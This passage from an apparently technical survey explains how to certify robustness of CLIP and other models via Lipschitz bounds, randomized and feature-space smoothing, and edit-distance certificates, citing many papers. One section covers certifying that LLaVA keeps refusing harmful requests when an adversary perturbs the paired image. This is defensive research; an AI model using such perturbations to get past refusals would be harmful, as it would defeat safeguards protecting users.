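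If both matrix norms are 1 and the text has CLIP's maximum of 77 tokens, the bound is about 34 for r = 1 and about 3,000 for r = 10. Meyer and colleagues also quote a bound by Geshkovski and colleagues (2023) that does not depend on the number of tokens but grows exponentially with r². In the same example, it is slightly better for r = 1, at about 30, but useless for r = 10, at about 10^89. These figures are for one layer, and a proof for the whole encoder has to combine the bounds for a dozen or more layers.

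Transformers keep their tokens at a moderate size with layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. This limits r, but layer normalisation has no useful Lipschitz constant, because when a token's entries are nearly equal, it divides by a number close to zero and greatly magnifies small differences. Implementations usually add a small constant to the divisor, which makes the Lipschitz constant finite but still very large.

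Bounds that use more information about a particular input can be much smaller. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, bound the slope of an attention head at a given input X by

‖W‖ · (‖P‖ + 2·‖X‖²·‖A‖·s),

where P is the matrix of attention weights and s measures how strongly those weights respond to a change in the scores. The value of s is at most 1/2, which it approaches when a token's attention is split evenly between two tokens. It is about 0.005 when attention is spread evenly over 196 tokens, and at most about 0.02 when 99% of it goes to one token. Earlier bounds ignored the attention weights, so they had to allow for the worst split every time.

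Yudin and colleagues compared their formula with earlier ones on ViT-L, a large image transformer, using 5,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Their bound was the tightest by a considerable margin when averaged over all heads and layers. But it bounds the slope at one picture, and a certificate needs a bound that holds for every picture within the radius. The attention weights and the tokens both change with the picture, so the proof must track their possible ranges through every layer. The ViT-L comparison does not include that step.

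They also trained a smaller image transformer to keep s low. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this reduced the measured slopes of the whole model, but the model remained easy to fool. Accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks, rose only from 2.1% to 3.6% when each colour value could change by up to 2/255. Accuracy without an attack fell from 91.1% to 88.8%.

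### The final rescaling to unit length

CLIP's last step divides each embedding by its own length, which can greatly increase the distance between embeddings near the zero vector. For example, the vectors (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) are about 0.014 apart. Rescaling turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are about 1.41 apart, a hundredfold increase. Vectors ten times shorter would give a factor of 1,000, and the factor grows without limit as the vectors approach zero.

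If every vector has length at least ρ before rescaling, the rescaling step has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/ρ. A global bound for CLIP's embeddings would therefore need a proof that no image produces a vector close to zero. *Location Encoders*, a 2026 paper on networks that turn map coordinates into CLIP-style embeddings, treats the whole encoder, including this step, as Lipschitz, but it requires a non-degeneracy condition.

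A local bound is easier to prove. Suppose the network before the rescaling step has a proven bound K, and the cat photograph produces a vector of length 10 before rescaling. Any picture within distance ε of the photograph produces a vector of length at least 10 − K·ε, so the whole encoder has a Lipschitz constant of at most K/(10 − K·ε) within that distance. With K = 1 and ε = 1 this is 1/9, close to the 0.1 in the earlier example. Scaling down the last layer would reduce K but not this bound, because the vector would become shorter by the same factor.

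So a value near 0.1 is possible in principle if someone can prove a bound of about 1 for the rest of the network.

### Training a transformer under a guaranteed bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tried to build transformers with small Lipschitz bounds from the start (*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*). Their models were language models that predict the next token. They removed layer normalisation, used weighted averages for the residual connections and divided the attention scores by a larger number than usual. After every training step, they limited how much each weight matrix could stretch its input.

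Newhouse and colleagues first find the largest size that tokens can reach at each layer, because the attention bound depends on it. They then combine the bounds of the blocks, layer by layer. If tokens never exceed size 1, each attention block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and the bound doesn't grow with depth. They couldn't reach good accuracy under that restriction, so they relaxed it, and the bound then grew quickly with depth.

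The method worked well on a small scale. A three-layer model with about two million parameters, trained on Shakespeare's text, had a Lipschitz bound below 2 and predicted 60% of tokens correctly. Its prediction loss was 1.29, better than a published baseline's 1.47, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been tuned carefully.

They then trained models with 145 million parameters on web text. The baseline is a version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, that other developers had heavily optimised for fast training. The table shows how accuracy and the proven bound changed with the limit on the weight matrices. "Largest activation" is the largest number inside the model during a test.

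| Model | Limit on each weight matrix | Proven Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Constrained | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Constrained | 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% | 292 |
| Constrained | 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% | 160 |

The last model matched the baseline after training on four times as much text. Two other ways of enforcing the limit of 8 gave bounds of 10^105 and 10^134, with slightly lower accuracy. Without a limit, the redesigned network failed to train. The constraints were therefore useful, but the model with competitive accuracy had a bound of 10^264, or a factor of 100 billion at each of 24 residual connections if spread evenly.

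With the margin of 0.06 and the caption distance of 0.775 from the earlier example, putting this number into the margin formula would give a radius of about 8 × 10^−266. 32-bit arithmetic would round that to zero, and the smallest possible change to a picture with 256 levels per colour is far larger, at 1/255, or about 0.004. The calculation only illustrates the scale, because Newhouse and colleagues measure changes by the largest root-mean-square size of any token, not by ℓ2 distance between pictures.

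For such pictures, we can get a much better bound without analyzing the network. Two different pictures are at least 1/255 apart, and two embeddings of length one are at most 2 apart, so L = 510 is valid for every encoder with CLIP's final step. This bound is still too large to certify anything in the example, where the threshold is about 20. A layer-by-layer proof improves on it for these pictures only if it gives a bound below 510.

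The true Lipschitz constant of the 145-million-parameter model is probably far below the bound of 10^264. Its largest activation across a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, and Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case. However, this evidence comes from ordinary text and concerns the size of the activations, not how fast they change with the input. Newhouse and colleagues mention existing methods that could tighten the bound but did not apply them, and they suggest that real progress may need a different architecture or something other than a global bound.

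Much smaller bounds are possible in simpler networks without loss of accuracy. Newhouse and colleagues trained two networks without attention on the CIFAR-10 photographs, and both classified about 45% correctly. One had a Lipschitz bound of 7,618.8 and the other 15.2. The network with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy as ℓ2 attacks became stronger.

### Image models built for certification

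The image models with the best Lipschitz certificates avoid attention. They use layers that each have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the product of these constants is also at most 1 at any depth. Many use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Because orthogonal layers don't stretch any direction, they avoid the mismatch between layers that makes the product a loose bound in ordinary networks.

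Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep the matrices orthogonal or close to it. A penalty during training pushes them towards orthogonality but does not guarantee it. A formula can turn any set of trainable numbers into a suitable matrix, though this adds some computation to each training step. The third way is to change the training algorithm so that every update moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

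Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use the third approach in *LipNeXt*. Their network has neither attention nor convolutions, the small sliding filters that most certified image models use. To combine information from neighbouring parts of the image, a layer applies an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of the values to adjacent positions and applies the inverse of the matrix. Orthogonal matrices preserve length and shifting only rearranges the values, so the whole operation has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1.

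With this design, Hu and colleagues trained models with one to two billion parameters, far more than the transformers of Newhouse and colleagues. On ImageNet, they improved certified accuracy over earlier Lipschitz models by up to 8% at an ℓ2 radius of 1. They also report the best certified accuracy among such models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Very large image models can thus have a Lipschitz constant of 1, at least when they don't use attention.

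A small Lipschitz constant certifies a useful radius only if the margin is large enough. Brau and colleagues compared a ResNet-56, an ordinary convolutional network, with a network of Lipschitz constant 1 on the same CIFAR-10 photograph. The ResNet's margin was 10.2, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 reduced it to zero and changed the network's answer. The constrained network had a certified radius of about 0.24, more than three times that distance.

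More training data also increases certified accuracy, though with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 experiment where certified accuracy rose by about 5% each time the training set doubled. They also cite gains of up to 8% from adding AI-generated images.

The Lipschitz bounds proved in the theorems may not hold exactly in the implementations. Hu and colleagues train with low-precision arithmetic to save time, and rounding can leave a matrix slightly non-orthogonal. Brau and colleagues note that whether the constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic used throughout the procedure, not just in the final certification step.

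Brau and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that, to their knowledge, no transformer had been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models, and that Lipschitz versions of the transformer were better suited to stabilising training than to certification. CLIP is further from certification than these redesigned transformers because it has dot-product attention, layer normalisation and ordinary residual connections, and OpenAI did not train it to have a small Lipschitz bound.

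An operator who wants Lipschitz certificates for images would therefore do better to train a new image encoder with layers like LipNeXt's than to look for a bound on CLIP's existing weights. The new encoder would still need embeddings with a large enough norm before the final normalization, and large enough margins between captions, to give a useful certified radius. Its certificates would cover only changes to the image. Text classifiers with a proven bound per edit exist, but the text encoder in a dual-encoder model would need its own bound.

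## Certifying the image input by adding noise

An operator can keep CLIP's image encoder and still certify decisions by using randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. The certificate depends only on the votes, so it doesn't require a Lipschitz bound for the encoder. However, it covers the smoothed classifier, not the original model, so the operator has to answer every query by vote for the certificate to apply.

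### From noisy votes to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard procedure in 2019, and Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, apply it to CLIP. To make a noisy copy, the certification program adds a separate random number to every colour value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. It then certifies a picture in four steps:

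1. Run the model on a small batch of noisy copies and find the most frequent class, A.
2. Run the model on a new, larger batch, often 100,000 copies, and count the votes for A.
3. Use the count to compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, the probability that the model answers A for a random noisy copy. The bound is too high with a probability of at most α, often 0.001.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, answer A with a certified radius of σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A), using the bound for p_A. Otherwise, decline to answer.

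Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.25 and a lower bound of 0.9 on p_A, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32. The procedure uses a second batch because A may have won the first one partly by chance, and reusing those votes would overstate p_A.

For the same vote share, more copies give a higher confidence bound and a larger radius. If A gets 90% of 100,000 votes, the bound is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.316. With 90% of 1,000 votes, the radius is only 0.28. Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius, because a finite sample can't rule out a small share of votes for other classes. The table shows this limit for α = 0.001.

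| Noisy copies, all voting for A | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius | Radius for σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |

The radius in step 4 assumes that a single rival gets all the remaining votes. If the program also has an upper bound p_B on the probability of the strongest rival, the theorem gives a radius of (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). This can help when there are many captions. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.5 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.16, whereas the rule in step 4 gives no certificate.

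The confidence level applies to each picture separately. With α = 0.001, an operator who certifies 1,000 pictures should expect up to one invalid certificate.

### A Lipschitz constant set by the noise

A small change to a picture shifts all its possible noisy copies by the same small amount, so their distribution stays almost the same. p_A therefore changes only gradually, even if the model's answers to single pictures change abruptly. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extends a 2019 proof by Salman and colleagues that bounds how fast this change can be. The function from a picture x to Φ⁻¹(p_A(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the encoder's own constant.

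The proof is based on the model whose p_A changes fastest when the picture moves in a given direction. For a fixed value of p_A, that model answers A on exactly one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction. Its p_A changes at a rate of φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. Φ⁻¹ multiplies small changes in p_A by 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)), so the density terms cancel, and Φ⁻¹(p_A) changes at a rate of at most 1/σ for any model.

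The certified radius is then a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, as in the earlier certificates. The margin is Φ⁻¹(p_A), which depends on the encoder and reaches zero when p_A falls to 1/2. The Lipschitz constant is 1/σ for any encoder, which gives a radius of σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

More noise lowers the Lipschitz constant, but it usually lowers p_A too. For a linear classifier with two classes, these effects cancel exactly. If the image is at distance D from the boundary, p_A is Φ(D/σ) and the radius is D for every σ. Deep networks don't follow this rule. CLIP learned from clean images, and Nirala and colleagues found that its certified accuracy dropped considerably as they increased the noise.

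The noise is also much larger than the changes it protects against. In an image of CLIP's input size, noise with σ = 0.25 has an ℓ2 length of about 97, roughly 300 times the certified radius of 0.32. The model therefore has to recognise images under heavy random noise to resist small changes in the most harmful direction.

Some researchers combine smoothing with a Lipschitz bound for the model, where one exists. Suppose the model gives two classes scores that add up to 1, and smoothing averages the scores instead of counting votes. The winner's average is 0.9 and σ is 0.25. Smoothing alone gives a radius of 0.32. If the score has a proven Lipschitz constant of 1, its average has the same bound, which gives a radius of 0.40. Both methods limit how fast the average can fall as the image changes, and applying the stricter limit at each value from 0.9 down to 0.5 gives a radius of 0.41. This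 is not yet useful for CLIP because nobody has proved a small enough Lipschitz bound.

### Certifying CLIP for new captions

A zero-shot classifier uses its caption embeddings as weights, so changing the captions changes the classifier, and the old certificates no longer apply. Certifying again from scratch is slow. Nirala and colleagues needed about 67 seconds per image to run 100,000 noisy copies through RN50, a CLIP model with a convolutional image encoder.

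Nirala and colleagues first tried to reuse the certificates of similar captions. They treated 70 of OpenAI's 80 suggested caption templates for ImageNet as known and the other 10 as new. Even when two templates' embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.98, p_A for the same picture often differed widely between them, so similar captions do not guarantee similar certificates.

Comparing the votes on each picture worked better. If a new template and a known one disagree on at most a share ζ of noisy copies, subtracting ζ from the known template's p_A gives a valid lower bound for the new template. With p_A = 0.9, ζ = 0.01 and σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.31 instead of 0.32. Estimating the disagreement takes only 10,000 noisy copies. But for RN50 at σ = 0.25, only about 30% of the ImageNet pictures had a known template that disagreed with the new one on less than 1% of the copies. The method was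 1.32 times as fast as starting from scratch, but at σ = 1 it was slightly slower.

Their main method, Open Vocabulary Certification, gains far more speed by storing the embeddings of the noisy copies, which depend on the picture but not on the captions. For a new set of captions, the program only needs to compute the caption embeddings, compare them with the stored image embeddings and count the votes. This took about 1.44 seconds per picture for RN50, a 46-fold speed-up, and gave exactly the same radii as a full run. The speed-up grows with the amount of computation the image network requires and exceeded 1,000-fold for the largest one tested.

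The stored embeddings take up 204.8 MB per picture for RN50, or about 100 GB for 500 pictures. The first certification of each picture is also no faster than before. The method therefore helps an operator who tests many captions on a fixed collection, but not a service that mostly receives new pictures.

If an operator tries 80 templates on the stored embeddings of the same noisy images and keeps the one with the largest radius, the 99.9% confidence level no longer holds for the chosen template. Using α = 0.001/80 for each template would restore it.

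To save storage, Nirala and colleagues also tried replacing the stored embeddings with a multivariate normal distribution fitted to them. Its mean and covariance matrix need only 8.4 MB per picture. For RN50, drawing new embeddings from this distribution and counting their votes is 137 times as fast as a full run. But the confidence bound then describes the fitted distribution, and nobody has proved how far that can differ from the encoder's real embeddings, so the resulting radius is an uncertified estimate.

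In tests by Nirala and colleagues, some of the larger estimated radii exceeded those from real noisy copies. Large radii are especially sensitive to errors in the fit because they depend on rare votes against the winner. Reducing the share of such votes from 0.1% to 0.01% increases the radius from 3.09σ to 3.72σ. Lowering the estimated p_A by 1% almost always removed the overestimates, but it also limits the radius to about 2.3σ. They chose this correction by experiment, so the corrected radius is still not proven.

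### Radii before and after resizing

CLIP resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels and then standardises its colours. Nirala and colleagues add the noise after these steps, so their radii measure changes to the processed picture, not to the original file, which an attacker would usually change.

The difference is large for CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels. If the program enlarges them by repeating pixels, each original pixel becomes a 7 by 7 block of identical pixels. A change of size c in one colour value then becomes 49 changes of size c, with a combined ℓ2 length of √49·c, or 7c. A certified radius of 0.35 in the enlarged image therefore guarantees a radius of only 0.05 in the original. Other ways of enlarging an image give somewhat different factors.

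Standardising the colours increases the factor further. CLIP subtracts an average from each colour value and divides by a standard deviation of about 0.27, which makes every change nearly four times as long. Together, the two steps reduce a radius of 0.25 in CLIP's input to about 0.009 in the original picture. That covers a change of 2 in a single colour value on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

For large photographs, resizing instead increases the certified radius. If the program halves the width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels, every change shrinks to at most half its length, so the radius for the original is at least twice the radius for the resized image. Standardising the colours still reduces the radius. Nirala and colleagues certified CLIP on the original ImageNet photographs and found that its certified robustness was very limited.

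They also compared CLIP with ResNet-101, an ordinary image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The two had similar accuracy on unaltered pictures, but CLIP was less robust, even though its radii applied to the enlarged pictures and ResNet-101's to the originals, which favoured CLIP.

### Averaging the embeddings

Xia and colleagues smooth the encoder instead of the classifier, a method called feature-space smoothing. They average the embeddings of noisy copies of the image and prove a limit on how far an attacker can turn this average away from the clean embedding. The same limit holds for every set of captions, so new captions don't require a new run of the image encoder.

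The certificate uses a score Ŝ, defined as half of one plus the average cosine between the clean embedding and the noisy ones. If noise leaves the embedding unchanged, Ŝ is 1. If the average cosine is 0.8, Ŝ is 0.9. After an image change of length at most ε, the cosine between the clean embedding and the new average is at least

2Φ(Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) − ε/σ) − 1,

provided this value is positive. The proof reuses the smoothing result for votes. The quantity being averaged, (1 + cosine)/2, always lies between 0 and 1, so applying Φ⁻¹ to its average again gives a function with Lipschitz constant 1/σ. The average of several unit vectors has length at most one, so rescaling it to length one can only increase a positive cosine.

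For Ŝ = 0.9, σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, the formula guarantees a cosine of at least 0.62. Even at ε = 0, it guarantees only 0.8, because that is the average cosine under noise alone. Xia and colleagues report the radius within which the cosine stays at or above 0.5, which is σ·(Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) − Φ⁻¹(0.75)). The radius in this example is 0.15.

A cosine of 0.5 allows the embedding to turn by 60°, which is too much to protect most CLIP decisions. In the earlier example, the cat photograph had a margin of 0.06 and the two caption embeddings were 0.775 apart. The smallest turn that can change the label to "dog" has a sine of 0.06/0.775, so it is only about 4.4°.

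To certify such a decision, Xia and colleagues calculate the cosine γ at which the embedding could first reach the boundary between the winning caption and a rival:

γ = √(1 − m²/‖v_A − v_B‖²).

The certified radius is σ·(Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) − Φ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2)), using the largest γ if there are several rivals. The geometry is the same as in the pairwise Lipschitz formula, except that the limit is on the angle instead of the distance. For the cat photograph, γ is about 0.997, so the formula gives a positive radius only if noise leaves the embedding almost unchanged. The table shows this for σ = 0.25.

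| Average cosine under noise | Radius for keeping the cosine at 0.5 or above | Radius for keeping "cat" ahead of "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.15 | None |
| 0.99 | 0.48 | None |
| 0.999 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| 0.9999 | 0.80 | 0.23 |

Counting votes can certify such a photograph more easily. Noise may rotate the embedding by 20° in directions that hardly affect the choice between "cat" and "dog". Most noisy copies still vote for "cat", so p_A stays high. The average cosine doesn't include the direction of the rotation, so the feature-space certificate has to cover the most harmful one.

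### Making the encoder steadier under noise

Encoders trained on clean pictures perform poorly on noisy ones. Xia and colleagues leave the encoder unchanged and add two small trained networks, a denoiser and a mapper. The denoiser, which has about 10 million parameters, removes noise from the picture before it reaches the encoder. The mapper then moves the encoder's output closer to the embedding of the clean picture. They note that PromptSmooth, a 2024 method by Hussein and colleagues for specialised models such as medical ones, adapts the prompts instead.

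Xia and colleagues tested 2,500 ImageNet photographs from 50 classes, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP are other dual encoders. The table gives the average radius within which the cosine stays at least 0.5.

| Encoder | σ = 0.25, encoder alone | σ = 0.25, with added networks | σ = 0.5, encoder alone | σ = 0.5, with added networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.118 | 0.267 | 0.101 | 0.455 |
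| SigLIP 2 | 0.130 | 0.304 | 0.134 | 0.514 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.068 | 0.248 | 0.009 | 0.363 |

The added networks more than doubled every average. Without them, increasing the noise from 0.25 to 0.5 didn't help CLIP, because lower scores cancelled the benefit of a smaller Lipschitz constant. But even with the added networks and σ = 0.25, the radius for CLIP was at least 0.5 on 0.0% of photographs. By the formula, almost none of them had an average cosine as high as 0.993, so a decision with a margin as narrow as the one between "cat" and "dog" could be certified for almost none of them.

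Robustness measured under attack was much higher than certified robustness. For CLIP with the added networks and σ = 0.5, only 0.8% of photographs had a certified radius of at least 0.75. But when Xia and colleagues ran APGD, a strong attack with full access to the networks, 98% of the attacked embeddings kept a cosine above 0.5 at an ℓ2 distance of 2. At a distance of 8, only 5.4% did.

### From embeddings to predictions

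Xia and colleagues then used their formula to certify predictions. For ImageNet, they trained one extra layer that turns an image embedding into a vector, which the classifier compares with one learned vector for each of the 50 classes. They compared their certificates with those from ordinary smoothing by vote, using CLIP with the added networks, σ = 0.5 and 10,000 noisy copies.

| Certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
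|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-space smoothing | 86.7% | 79.0% | 72.6% | 63.6% | 50.0% |
| Smoothing by vote | 86.8% | 79.0% | 73.3% | 63.2% | 53.0% |

These radii are much larger than those for the embeddings. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the wide margins between the classes, but margins alone can't explain it. By their formula, a prediction's radius can exceed the one for cosine 0.5 only if γ is below 0.5, and with 50 evenly spread class vectors γ can't fall below about 0.7. If the certificates are correct, the trained layer's output must also vary less under noise than the embedding does. The results are therefore little evidence of how robust a zero-shot classifier is when it compares CLIP's embeddings directly with captions.

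Xia and colleagues tested that case on COCO, where the task was to match a photograph to its caption. CLIP ranked the correct caption first for 56.1% of unaltered photographs. They report certified accuracies of 19.6% at radius 0.125 and 9.3% at radius 0.5, using σ = 0.25 and the added networks. They attribute the lower figures to the small margins between similar captions.

The 9.3% is hard to reconcile with the results for the embeddings. A photograph has a larger radius for retrieval than for cosine 0.5 only if its margin over every rival caption exceeds 0.87 times the distance between that caption and the correct one. Most matching pairs in COCO have a cosine below 0.35, so if the rivals' scores are positive, every rival caption would have to be within about 0.4 of the correct one. Thousands of captions about different scenes can't all be that similar. The share certified for retrieval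 at radius 0.5 should therefore be no larger than the share for cosine 0.5, which was 0.0% on ImageNet at the same noise level. Unless the COCO photographs are far steadier under noise, the reported retrieval radii can't follow from the formula as stated.

The feature-space certificates also seem to leave out a statistical correction. Xia and colleagues use a lower confidence bound on p_A for smoothing by vote, but compute the radius for their own method from the estimated Ŝ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard way to bound an average, would subtract about 0.019 from Ŝ for 10,000 copies at 99.9% confidence. The highest possible score would then be 0.981, but the cat photograph needs more than 0.9985. Sharper inequalities subtract less when the samples barely vary, but certifying small margins would still take many copies.

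Feature-space smoothing can also protect the image encoder inside a generative model. Xia and colleagues added it to LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, and had the model classify 500 ImageNet pictures. Under the FOA attack, which can change each colour value by up to 16/255, accuracy was 3.8% without the defence, 70.4% with smoothing alone and 87.2% with both smoothing and the added networks. They used only eight noisy copies, which raised the time per picture in a captioning test from 0.53 to 0.89 seconds.

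This result is empirical. An attack of that size can have an ℓ2 norm of about 24 in a 224 by 224 pixel image, far beyond any of the certified radii. The encoder's certificate also doesn't cover the answer the decoder generates, because no formula relates a change in the embedding to a change in that text.

### Searching with a picture and a text

In composed image retrieval, a query combines a picture with a text that describes a change to it, such as a photograph of a dress and the words "the same in red". *Optimizing Certified Radius of Zero-shot Composed Image Retrieval via Text Guidance* (2026) certifies such searches against perturbations of the picture. The system averages the embeddings of noisy copies of the picture and adds the embedding of the text. As with the audio and video classifiers, the top result's lead over a rival is the sum of a part from each input, so a text that increases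 the lead allows the system to certify larger perturbations of the picture.

Suppose the image alone puts the right result ahead by 0.02 and the text adds 0.04. The total lead of 0.06 is three times the lead from the image alone, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the averaged image embedding can move three times as far before the rival could win, provided the attacker does not change the text.

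The system subtracts an allowance for sampling error from the lead and does not certify a query if nothing remains. With 10,000 noisy copies, it failed to certify about 38% of the queries for which it could find the right image. The share fell to 24% with 25,000 copies, 17% with 50,000 and 13% with 75,000. Sampling is slow with large models. For an encoder with two billion parameters, even 1,000 noisy copies took about a minute per query.

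### Certifying generated answers

For generative models, Seferis and colleagues use a second language model, which they call the oracle, to assign each answer to a category, and then count votes for the categories. The oracle can label answers as harmful or harmless, or match a robot's output to one of a fixed set of commands. For open questions, it checks whether a new answer means the same as an earlier one, and the largest group of equivalent answers wins. The rest of the procedure is ordinary smoothing by vote.

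The oracle sometimes makes mistakes. Seferis and colleagues assume that it mislabels answers of either kind at the same rate e, which is below 1/2. If q is the share of answers that it labels harmless, the true share is

p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e).

For q = 0.9 and e = 0.05, the true share p is about 0.94. Whenever q is above 1/2, p is at least as large as q, so ignoring the mistakes gives a valid radius even when e is unknown.

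This conclusion depends on the two error rates being equal. Suppose the oracle labels 30% of harmful answers as harmless but never labels a harmless answer as harmful. If it labels 60% of all answers harmless, only about 43% actually are. The program would then certify "harmless" for a model that mostly gives harmful answers. An attacker may prefer harmful answers that look innocent, so an operator should measure the two error rates separately. The certificate always holds for the oracle's label, because the oracle can count as part of the classifier.

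Each vote also requires a complete generated answer, so the number of copies matters more than for CLIP. Seferis and colleagues derived an approximate rule for how the average certified radius grows with the number of copies n. Compared with an unlimited number of copies, it is smaller by a factor of about

1 − 1.64·z/√n,

where z is 3.29 for α = 0.001. The factor is 0.46 for 100 copies, 0.83 for 1,000 and 0.95 for 10,000. The rule assumes that p_A is above 0.7 for nearly all inputs.

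They tested it on LLaVA 1.6 with σ = 0.5, using harmful requests paired with a picture. They wanted to prevent an adversary from changing the picture so that the model stops refusing the request. With 100 noisy copies instead of 10,000, the average certified radius was about half as large, as the rule predicts, and certified accuracy fell by about 15%. For one of the requests they examined, the model mostly gave harmful answers even without an attack, so no number of copies could certify a refusal. A few copies are enough to spot such cases without a full run.

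On four A100 graphics cards, 50 copies took about 1.6 seconds, almost the same time as a single answer, because the cards can process the copies in parallel. 100 copies took 2.8 seconds, and 1,000 took about 38. A chatbot could therefore certify its refusals with a moderate delay if its operator accepts the smaller radii.

Each of these certificates holds for one fixed request, so it does not cover an attacker who can also reword the request. Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for letters and words, so smoothing text requires another kind of randomness, such as random edits.

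## Certifying the text input: edits, tokens and word embeddings

Certificates for text use several distances, and a change that is small in one may not be covered at any radius in another. The table gives the size of four changes to the caption "a good photo of a cat" in each distance, with a dash where no radius covers the change. The last column assumes that "excellent" is the closest synonym of "good".

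| Change | Character edits | Word edits | Words replaced | Steps along synonym lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" becomes "cut" | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| "good" becomes "excellent" | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "photo" becomes "pho to" | 1 | 2 | – | – |
| "now" added at the end | 4 | 1 | – | – |

### Character edits

*Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) builds text classifiers whose Lipschitz constant with respect to edit distance is at most 1. The method, LipsLev, uses a small convolutional network that turns each character into a vector, slides a window of five or ten characters along the text, adds up the results from all positions and computes the class scores from the total.

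Edit distance compares texts, but the layers inside the network pass on sequences of vectors. LipsLev therefore uses a related distance, ERP, in which inserting or deleting a vector costs its length and replacing one vector with another costs the distance between them. Each layer then gets its own bound:

- In the first layer, one character edit costs at most the length of the longest character vector or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater.
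- In the convolutional layer, a character appears in up to ten windows, and each window multiplies it by a different matrix. The bound is the sum of the ten matrices' norms.
- In the last layer, the bound is the distance between the weight vectors of the two classes.

The ReLU activation and the sum over positions do not increase the Lipschitz bound. LipsLev divides each layer's output by that layer's bound during training, so the whole network has a bound of 1. The certified radius is then the margin rounded down to a whole number, and computing it takes one run of the network. For example, a text whose top class leads by 2.4 keeps its label under any two character edits.

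The bound is easy to justify for replacements, which leave the other characters in place. An insertion shifts all later characters relative to the earlier ones, and the published formula appears to underestimate the effect of this shift for long windows. An example is the text "ababab…", with +1 as the vector for "a" and −1 for "b", and one window of 12 characters whose weights alternate between +1 and −1. The formula limits the effect of one edit to 24, but inserting an extra "a" in the middle lowers the score by 30. With a window of ten, the length used for AG-News, the same insertion lowers the score by 20, which equals the formula's limit.

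The table gives results on AG-News, which has four topics. The classifier was right on 74.80% of the unedited texts. The exhaustive check runs the classifier on every text one edit away, up to 85,686 texts. Interval bounds, an older method, track the range of values each part of the network can take.

| Method | Accuracy, one edit | Accuracy, two edits | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack (no guarantee) | 62.20% | 46.47% | 7.3 s |
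| Exhaustive check | 62.07% | Too slow | 29 s |
| Interval bounds | 29.10% | Not supported | 32 s |
| LipsLev | 38.80% | 13.93% | 0.01 s |

At one edit, the exhaustive check gives the true robust accuracy, which is rarely known for images, and LipsLev certifies just under two thirds of the texts that are robust. At two edits, LipsLev certified 75.33% on the long articles of Fake-News, although on a sample of only 50, while the best figure on the short film-review sentences of SST-2 was 1.83%. Long texts were generally easier to certify, probably because the scores add up evidence from every position, while an edit can change them by at most the same amount whatever the text's length.

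The constraint's main drawback is lower accuracy. On SST-2, networks with the constraint reached 63% to 67%, compared with 86% to 89% for networks of the same design without it. The unconstrained networks had Lipschitz bounds between 129 and 2,850, and none of their answers could be certified.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues list three obstacles to using the method on transformers. First, the tokenizer groups characters into tokens before they reach the network, and nobody has a Lipschitz bound for that step. Second, transformers that take single characters as input tend to perform poorly. Third, dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant, even for vector inputs. All three apply to CLIP's text encoder. A typo that changes how a word splits into tokens can also shift the position of every later token. In the convolutional network, each character enters only ten windows, whereas attention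 can carry a change to every other token.

### Word edits

Randomized smoothing avoids these obstacles because it needs only the model's predictions on noisy copies of the input. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) deletes each word at random with a fixed probability p, often 80% or 90%, and takes a vote over the model's predictions on many such copies. The model is RoBERTa, a pretrained language transformer, fine-tuned on texts with missing words.

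Suppose an attacker replaces r words. With probability p^r, the noise deletes all of them, and the attack leaves no trace. It can therefore change the vote share of any class by at most 1 − p^r. The winner can lose that much and the rival can gain it, so the answer is safe while

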